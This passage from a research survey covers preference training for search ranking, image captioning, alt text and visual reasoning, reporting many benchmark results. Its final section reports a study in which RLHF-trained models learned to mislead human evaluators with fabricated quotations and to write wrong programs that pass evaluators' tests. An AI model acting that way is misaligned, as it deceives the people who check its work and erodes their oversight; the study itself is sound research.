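3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrites some of the losing pages to match the winners on those five features, with instructions to preserve the facts. On average, 29% of losing pages take part in a round.
4. At every fifth round, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each page for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

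The ranker never changes, so any shift comes from the pages. A high rank mattered for visibility in a further way. When the same model wrote answers from the pages, a page it cited outranked one it did not cite about 85% of the time. (A system that writes such answers, like SearchLLM, has the additional task of staying faithful to the pages.)

Gao, Su and colleagues measured the correlation between a page's resemblance to the winners and its quality score. The correlation was weak at the start, and it fell in all six fields over the 20 rounds as more pages came to resemble the winners. The drop ranged from 0.018 for books to 0.107 for general web pages. In news, the correlation fell from 0.164 to 0.060, and in retail from 0.110 to 0.063.

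Rewriting alone does not seem to explain the fall. When the researchers had pages move towards randomly chosen features, the correlation changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news. When the features came from the winners, it changed by −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104. The debate comparison is the weakest, because the random-feature control started at 0.009 and had little room to fall.

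The pages did not get consistently worse. Their average quality hardly changed in several fields and rose in retail, whereas the over-optimised summarisers produced worse output as their reward rose. The main harm here was that the ranking became less informative. Real publishers might do more damage, because they can invent facts on purpose, or less, because they have to guess what the ranker rewards and the search engine can retrain it.

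Some rewrites contained invented content despite instructions to avoid it. An audit of 3,472 rewrites by another model found fabricated content in 3.4% and missing citations in 2.3%. These rates are low for a single edit, but a page that never reached the top tenth would be rewritten about six times in 20 rounds. If each rewrite carried an independent 3.4% risk, the page would have a nearly one in five chance of picking up at least one fabrication. The ranking loop has no check for fabrications.

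## Captions trained on human preferences

A vision-language model that writes captions usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a small projection layer converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the caption one token at a time. Each token depends on the image vectors, the instruction and the words already written. Two of those three inputs are text, so a caption can be fluent and plausible even when the model relies little on the image.

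### Why models name objects that are not there

*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model has written that the picture contains a knife and should next name a plate. When the researchers added visual noise to the image, "fork" became more probable than "plate". They suggest that the model was relying on which objects tend to appear together in its training data. With still more noise, the most probable word became "pixel".

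Models make the same error with clear photographs. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that many models mention a person whenever an image shows a street. The open model LLaVA-1.5 invented typical living-room objects in 25.2% of its descriptions overall, but in 41.8% of those of living rooms. For GPT-4V, the figures were 8.2% and 19.4%.

Training data can directly teach a model to hallucinate. Web text often mentions things that the accompanying picture doesn't show. Developers also often crop training images at random to add variety, which can remove an object that the caption still names. When Yu and colleagues put cropping back into their training, the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 59.6%.

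### One photograph, two captions

Suppose a photograph shows a brick library on a wet day. A red bicycle leans against the railing, a paper notice hangs on the door, and nobody is in sight. A model writes two captions:

- Short: "A bicycle leans against the railing outside a brick library."
- Rich: "A red bicycle leans against the railing outside a brick library on a wet day. A paper notice hangs on the door, and a woman on the steps is reading it."

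The short caption makes three statements, all true (the bicycle is against the railing, the building is a library, and it is brick). The rich one makes eight, of which six are true. The woman and her reading are invented. Different kinds of feedback turn these captions into different preference pairs:

| Feedback | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A sighted annotator picks the better caption | Either, depending on how much the false woman matters to the annotator | The other |
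| A blind reader picks the better caption | Probably the rich one, because the reader cannot see that the woman is missing | Short |
| An annotator corrects the errors | The rich caption without the woman | The rich caption as written |
| A language model adds errors to an accurate caption | Short | The short caption with, say, a scooter beside the bicycle |
| A score counts the share of true statements | Short (3 of 3) | Rich (6 of 8) |
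| A score counts all statements | Rich (8) | Short (3) |
| The image changes and the caption stays the same | The short caption with the photograph | The short caption with a damaged copy of the photograph |

The first row describes ordinary preference data. Yu and colleagues found that annotators often cannot agree on which of two long descriptions is better when each has different strengths and flaws. Even a clear choice may not give the model a correct caption to learn from, since both candidates can contain errors.

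### Correcting the wrong words

Yu and colleagues therefore asked annotators to rewrite only the parts of a description that were wrong. They used the corrected version as the chosen output and the original as the rejected one. The two share almost all their wording, so differences in length or style cannot explain much of the preference. They collected 1,400 pairs. The corrected texts averaged 64 words, with between two and three corrections each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

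Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an output, so a long correct passage can outweigh the few words that changed. Yu and colleagues replace that sum with a weighted average:

> score = (sum over unchanged tokens + γ × sum over corrected tokens) / (number unchanged + γ × number corrected)

Each sum is over log-probabilities, and γ is 5. If 10 of 60 tokens were corrected, they get a sixth of the total weight in ordinary DPO and half of it here.

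The base model was Muffin, which has a 13-billion-parameter language model. Before the preference stage, the researchers trained it on human-written answers to questions about images. The table shows the percentage of responses with hallucinations. The first row comes from Object HalBench, which compares the objects in a description with a full list of those in the photograph. For the other rows, people checked 146 responses.

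| Hallucination | Muffin | After question-answering data only | After both stages | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented object, automatic check | 50.5 | – | 12.2 | 13.6 |
| Wrong object, human check | 33.6 | 34.3 | 21.9 | 22.6 |
| Any type, human check | 74.7 | 65.1 | 55.5 | 45.9 |

The 34.8% reduction in hallucination reported in the abstract refers to objects in the human check, and all of it came from the corrections. The share of responses with any type of error fell by about a quarter, and half of that fall came from the question-answering data.

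The new loss contributed little. With ordinary DPO on the same corrections, 57.5% of the 146 responses had an error, only three more responses than with the new loss. The data mattered more, since 200 corrections reduced hallucinations about as much as roughly ten times as many ordinary comparisons from another project.

On LLaVA Bench, where GPT-4 scores the answers, the model's conversation score rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but its scores fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning. Yu and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the model became more trustworthy without becoming less helpful.

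### Adding errors and degrading the image

Zhou and colleagues avoid human labelling by starting from existing answers and creating worse ones, much as Lakara and colleagues did with summaries. Their method, POVID, uses 17,000 examples from LLaVA's own training data and makes two kinds of rejected output:

1. GPT-4V rewrites the answer with plausible errors. It adds objects that often occur together, changes how objects relate to one another, or alters attributes such as colour. One picture shows two men in a boat with a television, and GPT-4V gave them fishing poles.
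2. The model in training sees a noisy copy of the image. At each position in the accurate answer, it predicts the next token from the noisy image and the accurate words so far. Where the answer has "plate", it may predict "fork". These predictions form the second rejected output.

The second kind changes as training proceeds, so it keeps targeting the model's current mistakes. The loss combines both:

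> loss = −log σ( α × R(accurate) − β₁ × R(rewritten) − β₂ × R(noisy) )

R is the log-ratio log(π/π₀) from DPO, and for the last term both models see the noisy image. The three weights balance the parts.

Zhou and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on several kinds of preference data. The middle column shows scores on CHAIR, the standard measure of invented objects in captions, and the last column shows scores on the POPE test described earlier.

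| Preference data | Captions with an invented object | POPE score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 85.9 |
| Ordinary human comparisons | 54.0% | 81.5 |
| Corrections from Yu and colleagues | 44.6% | 86.2 |
| POVID, noisy images only | 50.4% | 85.2 |
| POVID, rewritten answers only | 39.6% | 86.0 |
| POVID, both | 31.8% | 86.9 |

Training on ordinary comparisons reduced invented objects in captions but made the model worse at answering whether an object was present. It also lowered the model's score for detailed description on LLaVA Bench from 53.4 to 43.3, while POVID raised it to 60.1. The table doesn't show that POVID's planted errors are better than human corrections, because POVID used about twelve times as many examples.

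POVID assumes the original answers are accurate. Yu and colleagues doubt this, because language models wrote most such datasets from text annotations of the images and included some hallucinations. If an original answer mentions an object that isn't in the image, POVID rewards the model for mentioning it.

Planted errors may also leave stylistic traces. In *Painting with Words*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on POVID's pairs and tested it on pairs it had not seen. It chose correctly in 99.5% of POVID's pairs but in only 30.6% of the human-corrected pairs from Yu and colleagues. A reward model trained on the human corrections chose correctly in 94.7% of the human-corrected pairs and 30.7% of POVID's. Guessing would give 50%, so each model did worse than chance on the other dataset. This may be because both learned to recognise edited text, which is the rejected version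 in POVID and the chosen version in the human corrections.

### Separate rewards for accuracy and richness

Ye, Zeng and colleagues take their pairs from captions that models write unprompted by any request for errors, and judge each caption statement by statement:

1. A model writes several captions for an image.
2. A language model splits each caption into the smallest statements that make sense alone.
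3. Several open vision-language models look at the image and answer whether each statement is correct.
4. The share of correct statements ranks the captions for accuracy, and the number of statements ranks them for richness.

A separate reward model is trained on each ranking with the usual pairwise loss. PPO then trains the captioner to raise the sum of the two rewards. The library captions show why both rankings are needed. The accuracy ranking favours the short caption and doesn't penalise it for leaving out the notice on the door. The richness ranking favours the rich caption, and would favour it even more if it included a second invented person.

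To test the result, the researchers built DeCapBench from 400 images with very detailed human-written descriptions. It measures a caption's precision (the share of its statements that are true) and recall (roughly the share of the reference description it covers). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table gives scores for LLaVA-1.5.

| Reward | 7B model | 13B model |
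|---|---|---|
| None | 24.50 | 25.55 |
| Accuracy only | 25.21 | 26.23 |
| Richness only | 10.03 | 15.11 |
| Both | 34.52 | 37.73 |

Rewarding richness alone gave very bad results, and rewarding accuracy alone helped very little. Rewarding both raised the score by 10 to 12 points. It also reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 47.8% to 5.1% for the 7B model. Zhou and colleagues measured a much higher baseline, 66.8%, for the same model, so CHAIR scores are only comparable within a study. Ye, Zeng and colleagues nevertheless list POVID's result as 31.8%, which matches the figure in POVID's own paper, beside their lower baseline.

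DeCapBench can rank a caption with an invented object above an accurate one. Suppose the reference description of the library photograph contains ten statements, including all the true ones in both captions. The short caption has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.3, which gives an F1 of 0.46. The rich caption has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.67. This ranking may well match people's preferences. On 500 captions, the benchmark's score correlated at 0.66 with expert ratings, compared with 0.42 for the next best metric.

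A stronger model trained this way, based on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, scored 55.65 on DeCapBench, against GPT-4o's 53.44. The benchmark splits and checks captions in much the same way as the training reward does, which gives the trained model an advantage. On WildVision, a test of general visual chat, the model scored 59.60 and GPT-4o scored 89.41.

### Learning to ignore the image

All the pairs so far, except POVID's noisy ones, attach two texts to the same image, so a model can learn which text people prefer without using the image. If the chosen captions tend to be more cautious or have a particular rhythm, imitating that style reduces the loss.

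To test whether DPO makes use of images, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, used it to train Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. On MMHalBench, a set of questions about images with answers graded by GPT-4, the model trained without images did as well as the other or slightly better, so the images apparently contributed nothing to the DPO training.

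Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 cannot reliably detect hallucinations on this benchmark, so its grading could hide a real benefit from the images. But DPO with images also failed to help on Object HalBench, which uses a list of objects instead of a grader. The share of responses with an invented object was 43.0% before training and 44.3% after.

The remedy is to add pairs in which the caption is the same and the image differs:

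> loss = −log σ( β × R(caption, original image) − β × R(caption, damaged image) )

R is again the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. If training changes the caption's probability by the same factor regardless of the image, the two terms are equal and the loss stays at log 2, about 0.69. The loss can fall only if the caption's probability, relative to the reference model, is higher with the right image than with the damaged one. A pleasing style no longer helps, because both terms use the same caption.

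Wang and colleagues make the damaged image by cropping the original. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, cropping caused hallucinations because training still treated the text as correct for the cropped image, whereas Wang and colleagues treat the cropped image as the wrong one. Their full method, mDPO, adds this loss to ordinary DPO, along with a third term that counters likelihood displacement by penalising any fall in the chosen caption's probability.

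| Result for Bunny | Before training | DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with an invented object (Object HalBench) | 43.0% | 44.3% | 27.0% |
| Responses with a hallucination (AMBER) | 64.9% | 58.9% | 37.7% |
| Share of the picture's objects mentioned (AMBER) | 75.6% | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| Score on questions with a false premise (out of 6) | 0.83 | 1.50 | 4.17 |

The last row is the most direct evidence that the model had started to use the image. The questions in that row assume something false about the picture, and a model that relies on the text tends to accept the assumption. Experts who compared answers from the two trained models rated mDPO's answers as better or equal in 89% of cases.

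Some of the gain came from Bunny mentioning fewer of the objects that were in the picture. Preference training doesn't always have this effect. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5, the share of responses with an invented object fell from 54.7% to 35.7%, while coverage of real objects rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.4%.

Most of the reduction in invented objects came from the image pairs. Without them, 40.3% of Bunny's responses contained an invented object, compared with 34.3% without the third term. The choice of damaged image also mattered. When the researchers used an unrelated photograph instead of a crop, the figure was 40.7%, probably because a model can spot a completely wrong picture without examining any detail. Similarly, summarisation models learned little about accuracy from pairs that were too easy to tell apart.

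### Ranked caption chains for video

A pair also treats every rejected caption as equally bad. In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) build longer orderings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first writes a detailed caption from the video and human captions. It then adds one error of a specified type, such as a wrong object or action, and repeats this on each result, so every new caption keeps all the earlier errors.

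For the library, the second caption in the chain might make the bicycle blue, and the third might keep that error and also move the notice to the window. The third is clearly worse because it adds an error to the second. Captions with separate errors are harder to rank. If a table is empty, for example, it is hard to say whether a caption that puts a bowl of fruit on it is better than one that puts a jug of water there.

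Training uses the Plackett-Luce loss described for search results, and each caption's score is its log-ratio multiplied by β. The researchers had to add a term that rewards ordinary next-word prediction, because the model's ability to write collapsed without it. They compared this ranking loss with DPO on only the top two captions of each chain and supervised training on only the top one.

The main experiment on the vision encoder used Qwen2.5-VL, a 3-billion-parameter model. Developers often freeze the encoder during preference training and adjust only the language model. The table shows Claude's scores out of 10 for relevance, which includes accuracy.

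| Training | Encoder frozen | Encoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 7.31 | 7.34 |
| DPO on the top two captions | 7.33 | 7.35 |
| Ranking the whole chain | 7.34 | 7.46 |

Ranking beat the other methods only when the encoder was trained too. This makes sense because, if the encoder's vectors don't record the colour of the bicycle, the language model has no visual evidence for choosing between the first two captions and can only learn which wording tends to rank first.

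The gain is only about a tenth of a point, though. Claude also wrote the reference captions and the errors, although a second judge's relevance scores correlated with Claude's at 0.72. In a human test with another model, PerceptionLM-1B, people preferred the ranking model's captions to DPO's for 56 of 100 videos, which could easily be chance. They preferred them for 61 of 100 when the DPO model had trained on single added errors instead of chains, so the data may matter at least as much as the loss.

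Ranking also did not always reduce false statements. On ARGUS, a benchmark that penalises unsupported sentences, PerceptionLM's hallucination cost fell from 0.679 to 0.562, but Qwen's rose from 0.664 to 0.681. Blume and colleagues attribute Qwen's low initial hallucination cost to its short captions, which left out more detail.

### Alt text

Alt text is a description attached to an online image so that software can read it aloud to blind and low-vision people. It is shorter than a detailed caption, and what it should describe depends on the accompanying post. If someone posts the library photograph to sell the bicycle, the alt text should describe the bicycle. In a post about the library closing, the notice on the door matters more, and the short caption omits it.

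Few people write alt text. For *MCM-DPO*, Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025) searched more than 22 million Pinterest posts and found only about 150,000 with usable text, images and alt text. After adding an existing Twitter collection and filtering, they had 202,000 examples for supervised training and about 18,000 preference pairs. In each pair, the chosen alt text was written by the person who posted the image, with grammar corrected by Google's Gemini. The rejected text is a deliberately worse version written by Gemini. Gemini also compares the two texts in both orders, and rewrites the rejected one unless it prefers the human one both times.

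Their method extends the image pairs of mDPO to the post. Every example has three parts that training can replace with a worse version:

- the alt text, replaced with Gemini's version;
- the image, replaced with a noisy copy;
- the post, replaced with one from another example.

Replacing one, two or all three of the alt text, image and post gives seven combinations, each with its own DPO loss. The loss has a weight of 1 when only the alt text is replaced, 0.5 when only the image or only the post is replaced, and 0.2 for each of the other four combinations.

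Fu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6. The table shows two measures of how closely the model's captions match the wording of the person who posted the image. CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive words, and METEOR also counts related word forms as matches.

| Training | Pinterest CIDEr | Pinterest METEOR | Twitter CIDEr | Twitter METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2 | 31.5 | 49.9 | 21.3 |
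| Supervised | 99.3 | 41.1 | 144.6 | 33.3 |
| … then DPO | 157.7 | 40.8 | 146.3 | 36.3 |
| … then mDPO | 183.9 | 41.4 | 153.2 | 35.8 |
| … then MCM-DPO | 208.0 | 40.6 | 158.7 | 36.6 |

On Pinterest, MCM-DPO doubled the supervised model's CIDEr score, but METEOR fell slightly. On Twitter, both scores rose modestly. CIDEr may be a poor measure of caption quality. In tests by Ye, Zeng and colleagues, its correlation with human ratings of detailed captions was only 0.05, although it should suit short alt text better.

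People also wrote all the chosen texts, while Gemini wrote all the rejected ones. A model can therefore learn to sound less like Gemini and more like a Pinterest user, which would raise its scores on these metrics. Fu and colleagues argue that this effect is limited because they varied Gemini's outputs and filtered them by hand. In a human evaluation, judges preferred MCM-DPO's alt text in 39% of cases and DPO's in 10%, so the improvement isn't only in word overlap. They don't say in their description of the evaluation whether any of the judges were blind.

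The method also reduced hallucinations outside alt text. When the researchers trained LLaVA-1.6 on the human corrections from Yu and colleagues, the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination fell from 48.6% to 27.9%, compared with 38.9% for DPO. Coverage of real objects stayed at about 61%.

With the vision encoder frozen throughout, MCM-DPO reached a CIDEr score of 187.0 on Pinterest. Training the encoder only during the preference stage gave 184.8, and training it only during the earlier supervised stage gave 206.0. As in the video study, training the encoder at some point helped, but here nearly all the benefit came from the supervised stage.

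### Readers who cannot check the caption

The preferences in MCM-DPO come from people who post images, most of whom can presumably see them. Blind readers know better which details they need, but when choosing between two captions, they usually can't tell which is true.

*AI and Accessibility* (2019) reports that blind people trusted an image-captioning system too much, even when its captions made little sense. It describes another study in which a computer vision system's errors left blind users with misunderstandings that help from a person could not fully correct.

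Errors in modern captions are harder to notice because the captions are fluent and mostly right. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) cites earlier research in which blind and low-vision people caught only about half the errors when using object detection. It also cites a finding that they are more likely than sighted evaluators to consider a vision-language model's wrong answers plausible. This is the closest evidence on whether the two groups' preferences would differ. It concerns what people believe rather than which caption they choose, but someone who believes that the woman is on the library steps has no reason to rate the caption lower for mentioning her.

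Blind users notice many errors in captions. In *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a survey about product captions, participants rated how often they encountered problems, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Partly correct captions averaged 3.32, inaccurate ones 3.24, captions with extra false details 3.01 and completely invented ones 2.66. The ratings cover only errors that participants eventually discovered, so they may understate the real frequency. Partly correct captions can be especially hard to assess, and some of the resulting mistakes could be life-threatening.

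Participants in the same survey also complained about missing information, particularly brand names, varieties and ingredients. Very short captions are therefore not a safe way to solve the problem of trust, because someone with a food allergy needs an accurate list of ingredients.

People develop ways to check captions without seeing the image, but *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites research showing that errors remain hard to detect. Some users also misunderstand how these systems work and treat them as more authoritative than they are. In one study the paper describes, blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored an image by touch, in several layers, instead of only hearing a caption.

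The acceptable error rate also depends on the reader. *AI and Accessibility* points out that a label good enough for a sighted person's image search may not be safe for a blind pedestrian. Preference training includes no limit on errors unless developers add one. If blind readers choose the rich library caption because it mentions the notice, training makes the model more likely to mention both the notice and the invented woman.

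## Choosing among candidate captions and rationales

The captioning methods described so far all retrain the model that writes the captions. A developer can also leave that model unchanged and use best-of-n selection, which separates proposing a good caption from recognising one. Developers can choose among rationales in the same way, but it is harder to say what makes a rationale good.

### What a selector can and cannot do

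A selector can only choose from the captions the generator produced. If the generator mentions the notice on the library door in one caption out of 50, a pool of eight captions will include one that mentions it only 15% of the time, however good the scorer is.

A larger pool helps with this, but it also contains more captions that the scorer misranks. Suppose 30% of a generator's captions are accurate, 68% contain an error that the scorer detects, and 2% contain an invented detail so appealing that the scorer ranks them above every accurate caption. The selector then shows an accurate caption only if the pool contains at least one accurate caption and none from the 2%. With n candidates, the probability of this is 0.98ⁿ − 0.68ⁿ.

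| Candidates | Selector shows an accurate caption | Selector shows an appealing fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 4 | 71% | 8% |
| 8 | 81% | 15% |
| 16 | 72% | 28% |
| 64 | 27% | 73% |

A pool of eight candidates works best in this example. With 64, readers get an accurate caption less often than with no selector.

*RSRCC* (2026), which ranks captions for pairs of satellite images, explains that a selector does roughly what the optimal tuned policy does, but only within its pool of candidates. Both therefore favour whatever the scorer overrates. Selection usually moves less far from the starting model, though. Choosing among 64 candidates gives a KL divergence of at most about 3.2, whereas OpenAI's final summarisation policies reached 14 to 18.

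### Captions ranked by people

Researchers reranked captions before preference tuning. *Language Models for Image Captioning* (2015) reranked the 500 most probable captions for each image, using weights chosen to maximise BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human-written captions. The best combination scored 1.6 BLEU points higher than a simpler system, but human judges liked its captions no better. Judges rated the simpler system's captions as equal to or better than a human caption 5 percentage points more often than those of a third system with the same BLEU score.

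A scorer can learn from human judgments instead. Levinboim, Thapliyal and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Estimation for Image Captions Based on Large-scale Human Evaluations*, collected more than 600,000 crowd ratings and trained models to predict them. These models need no human-written caption for comparison, so they work on new images. More detailed judgments by trained raters confirmed that the models could filter out poor captions. A filter can also reject every candidate, which may be safer for a blind reader than providing the best of eight false captions.

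*Filter & Align* (2023) gets more comparisons from each annotator by asking for a ranking of eight to ten captions per image, which yields 28 to 45 pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs to select training data for other models. They froze the network that reads the image and caption and trained only a small scoring layer on top, so the scorer can't learn to penalise errors that aren't reflected in the frozen network's output.

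In *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment* (2025), people compared captions for 300 image-prompt pairs without knowing which system had written them. They preferred captions from ViMaR, a two-stage search guided by estimates of caption quality, to best-of-n captions in 66.0% of comparisons, and to captions from greedy decoding, which produces a single caption, in 69.7%. The difference is only 11 captions, which suggests that best-of-n selection improved little on greedy decoding, although the judges did not compare the two directly. They judged overall quality, so the results do not separate accuracy from richness.

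People may also reward length. *MONET* (2026) asked annotators to compare captions from five sources on 5,000 images and warned them that longer captions might contain fabricated details. The longer captions from Gemini and InternVL3 still ranked above the original web captions and those from a smaller model. These captions may have been better, since stronger models wrote them, but the votes don't show how many fabrications the annotators missed. One of the study's automatic scorers reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, so it would miss any later error.

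In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Caption Generation in Scientific Documents* (2025), three computer-vision experts judged captions for scientific figures. They often picked the system's long captions as the best but rarely picked its short ones as the worst. The paper suggests that the difference is due more to the experts' own length preferences than to caption quality.

Automatic scores tend to match human rankings more closely when the task is narrow. In *Captioning Daily Activity Images in Early Childhood Education* (2026), annotators ranked five captions per image by how accurately and professionally they named educational toys. A reward based on correct toy names had a Kendall's tau of 0.67 with the human rankings, meaning it ordered about 83% of pairs the same way. A general measure of similarity between image and text had a tau of 0.11, or about 55% of pairs. The toy-name reward requires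 an annotated list of the toys in the picture, so it can be used to train a captioner but not to choose a caption for a new, unannotated photograph.

### What makes a rationale good

Suppose someone asks whether the ground outside the library is wet or dry, and the correct answer is "wet". A judge who prefers one rationale to another may be rewarding a correct final answer, sound reasoning, a convincing explanation or a true account of how the model reached its answer. These can come apart:

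| Rationale, and how the model reached its answer | Correct answer | Sound reasoning | Convincing to someone who can't see the photograph | True account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The pavement reflects the railing, so it is wet." The model used the reflection. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "A woman on the steps has an umbrella, so it is wet." The model guessed. | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "The pavement reflects the railing, so it is wet." The model used the file name, "wet-day.jpg". | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

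Researchers also call a true account "faithful". The source it must match is the model's own computation, which a reader cannot inspect. The first and third rationales are identical, so a judge who sees only the text has no basis for preferring the true one.

### Labelling rationales by their answers

The final answer is the easiest part to check. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use it to label rationales for questions about photographs, charts and diagrams:

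1. GPT-4o receives an image, a question and the correct short answer, and writes a rationale that leads to the answer. The researchers discard cases in which it ends up with a different answer. The final dataset has 193,000 rationales.
2. An 8-billion-parameter vision-language model learns from these rationales and from the short answers.
3. The model writes 32 new rationales for each question, and a program checks their final answers.
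4. If between 25% and 85% of the answers are correct, the program pairs rationales that reached the right answer with ones that did not, at random. Each question gives up to three pairs. DPO then trains the model on 64,800 pairs.

Supervised training raised the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 62.7 to 74.4 when it gave a rationale before answering, and DPO then raised it to 75.3. DPO on 80,000 pairs from a project on reducing hallucinations reached only 74.6. The answer-based labels were therefore more useful for raising these scores, but the benchmarks don't measure the quality of the reasoning.

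Labels based only on the final answer can reward bad reasoning. Suppose that, of 100 rationales for a question, 40 are sound and always reach the right answer. The other 60 are unsound, but 15 of them still reach it, the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Then 15 of the 55 "preferred" rationales, or 27%, are unsound.

The problem is worse on harder questions. If 10% of the rationales are sound, 69% of the preferred ones are unsound. The question still qualifies for training because the model answers it correctly 32.5% of the time. The problem is much smaller when the answer is something like a number from a chart, because lucky guesses are rare. If 40% of the rationales are sound and the others have a 2% chance of reaching the right answer, only 3% of the preferred ones are unsound.

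Even so, the labels contain some information about reasoning, because every rejected rationale in these examples is unsound. A false statement that often leads to wrong answers will appear mostly in rejected rationales, and training will make it less probable. Zhang and colleagues found some sign of this when they used the tuned model to score rationales by their DPO log-ratio, which they also calculated for each token. In one chart question, the score fell sharply where the rationale had "Beef" instead of "Lamb". Choosing among candidates by this score also improved answers on three benchmarks. However, the researchers show only a few token-level examples and do not count how many rationales were sound.

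### Scoring the rationale as well as the answer

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Rationale-Answer Alignment of LVLMs via Self-Rationale Calibration*, judge whether a rationale supports its answer and fits the image. Their method has four stages:

1. A large model writes rationales for existing questions, with the correct answers in its prompt. Another model keeps the rationales that support the answer, are coherent and agree with general knowledge. The vision-language model learns from about 20,000 of them to give a rationale before each answer.
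2. The vision-language model writes several responses to each question, and a program keeps up to six that differ most. A scoring model compares every two responses in both orders, which takes 30 comparisons for six responses, and rates the difference from −5 to 5. Its prompt includes the correct answer and the results of a factual check. For this check, a language model writes three questions about the objects and details in each rationale, and the vision-language model answers them from the image.
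3. The program combines each response's total score with the probability that the vision-language model assigned to it. The highest-ranked response becomes the chosen output and the lowest-ranked one the rejected output.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs. The cycle then repeats with new responses.

The rationale about the woman with an umbrella should score poorly, because the factual check can test whether there is a woman on the steps. But the scoring model takes only text as input, so it relies on the vision-language model's answer. If that model wrongly reports a woman again, the check will support the false rationale.

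Wu and colleagues tested the method on MMStar, a benchmark of questions that require looking at an image.

| Stage | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-Next-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| After learning to give rationales | 34.7 | 42.6 |
| After preference training | 38.9 | 47.6 |

The factual checks helped despite their weakness. After one round of training, LLaVA-1.5 scored 36.5 with the checks and 35.2 without them. On questions about fine visual details, it scored 33.6 with them and 26.4 without. The scorer has only 1.5 billion parameters and learned from GPT-4o's ratings, but it worked about as well as two untuned models with 70 billion parameters.

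These gains are much larger than those from DPO methods designed for image descriptions, the best of which raised LLaVA-1.5 to 33.7. Better rationales could explain the improvement, but MMStar scores only the answers, not whether the rationales behind them are sound.

### Rejected answers with one planted error

Developers can add a known mistake to a correct answer so that they don't have to judge the mistakes a model makes naturally. *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to make a correct answer wrong while keeping its length and style almost the same. For example, GPT-4o changes a count of four planes in a picture to six. The prompt depends on the type of question, so a question about position gets a position error. For colours and counts, the prompt also lists recently used replacements so that GPT-4o doesn't repeat them. People checked 500 of the 30,000 pairs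 of correct and edited answers and found that 97% met the criteria.

VaPR's chosen and rejected answers differ on average by 6 word edits and 3 tokens in length. In POVID, the earlier dataset with errors added by GPT-4V, the averages are 30 and 16. During DPO, a model trained on POVID's pairs soon separated chosen from rejected answers perfectly, while models trained on VaPR's pairs improved more gradually. This supports the earlier suspicion that POVID's rejected answers can be recognised by their style.

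Wadhawan and colleagues report average relative gains of 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL across ten benchmarks. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the average score rose from 43.8 to 46.0. Supervised training on the same data instead lowered the score to 42.7, so the improvement came from the comparison with the planted errors.

Vision-language models tend to answer "yes" too often on yes-or-no questions. VaPR reduced this tendency, but the trained models answered "no" more often than "yes" on the test, which could be a new bias.

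Most of VaPR's pairs contain answers or descriptions rather than long rationales. VaPR's technique could also add a false step to a rationale while keeping its correct final answer. Such pairs would teach a model about reasoning errors that labels based only on the final answer miss.

### Explanations that persuade without being right

Human approval is a less reliable label than a known answer, because a model can earn it by becoming more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

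The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with RLHF, using three rewards. One came from human judgments of arguments about similar passages, and another from general preferences in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The third, used for programming, was passing the two simplest tests, which imitates how the evaluators checked programs. The table shows how people's judgments changed after training. The last column covers questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

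| Reward | Evaluators' approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments about passages | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Simple program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

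Before training, the models often defended wrong answers with irrelevant evidence or contradicted themselves. Afterwards, their arguments were more consistent and their fabricated evidence more convincing. One model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The models' incorrect programs also became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

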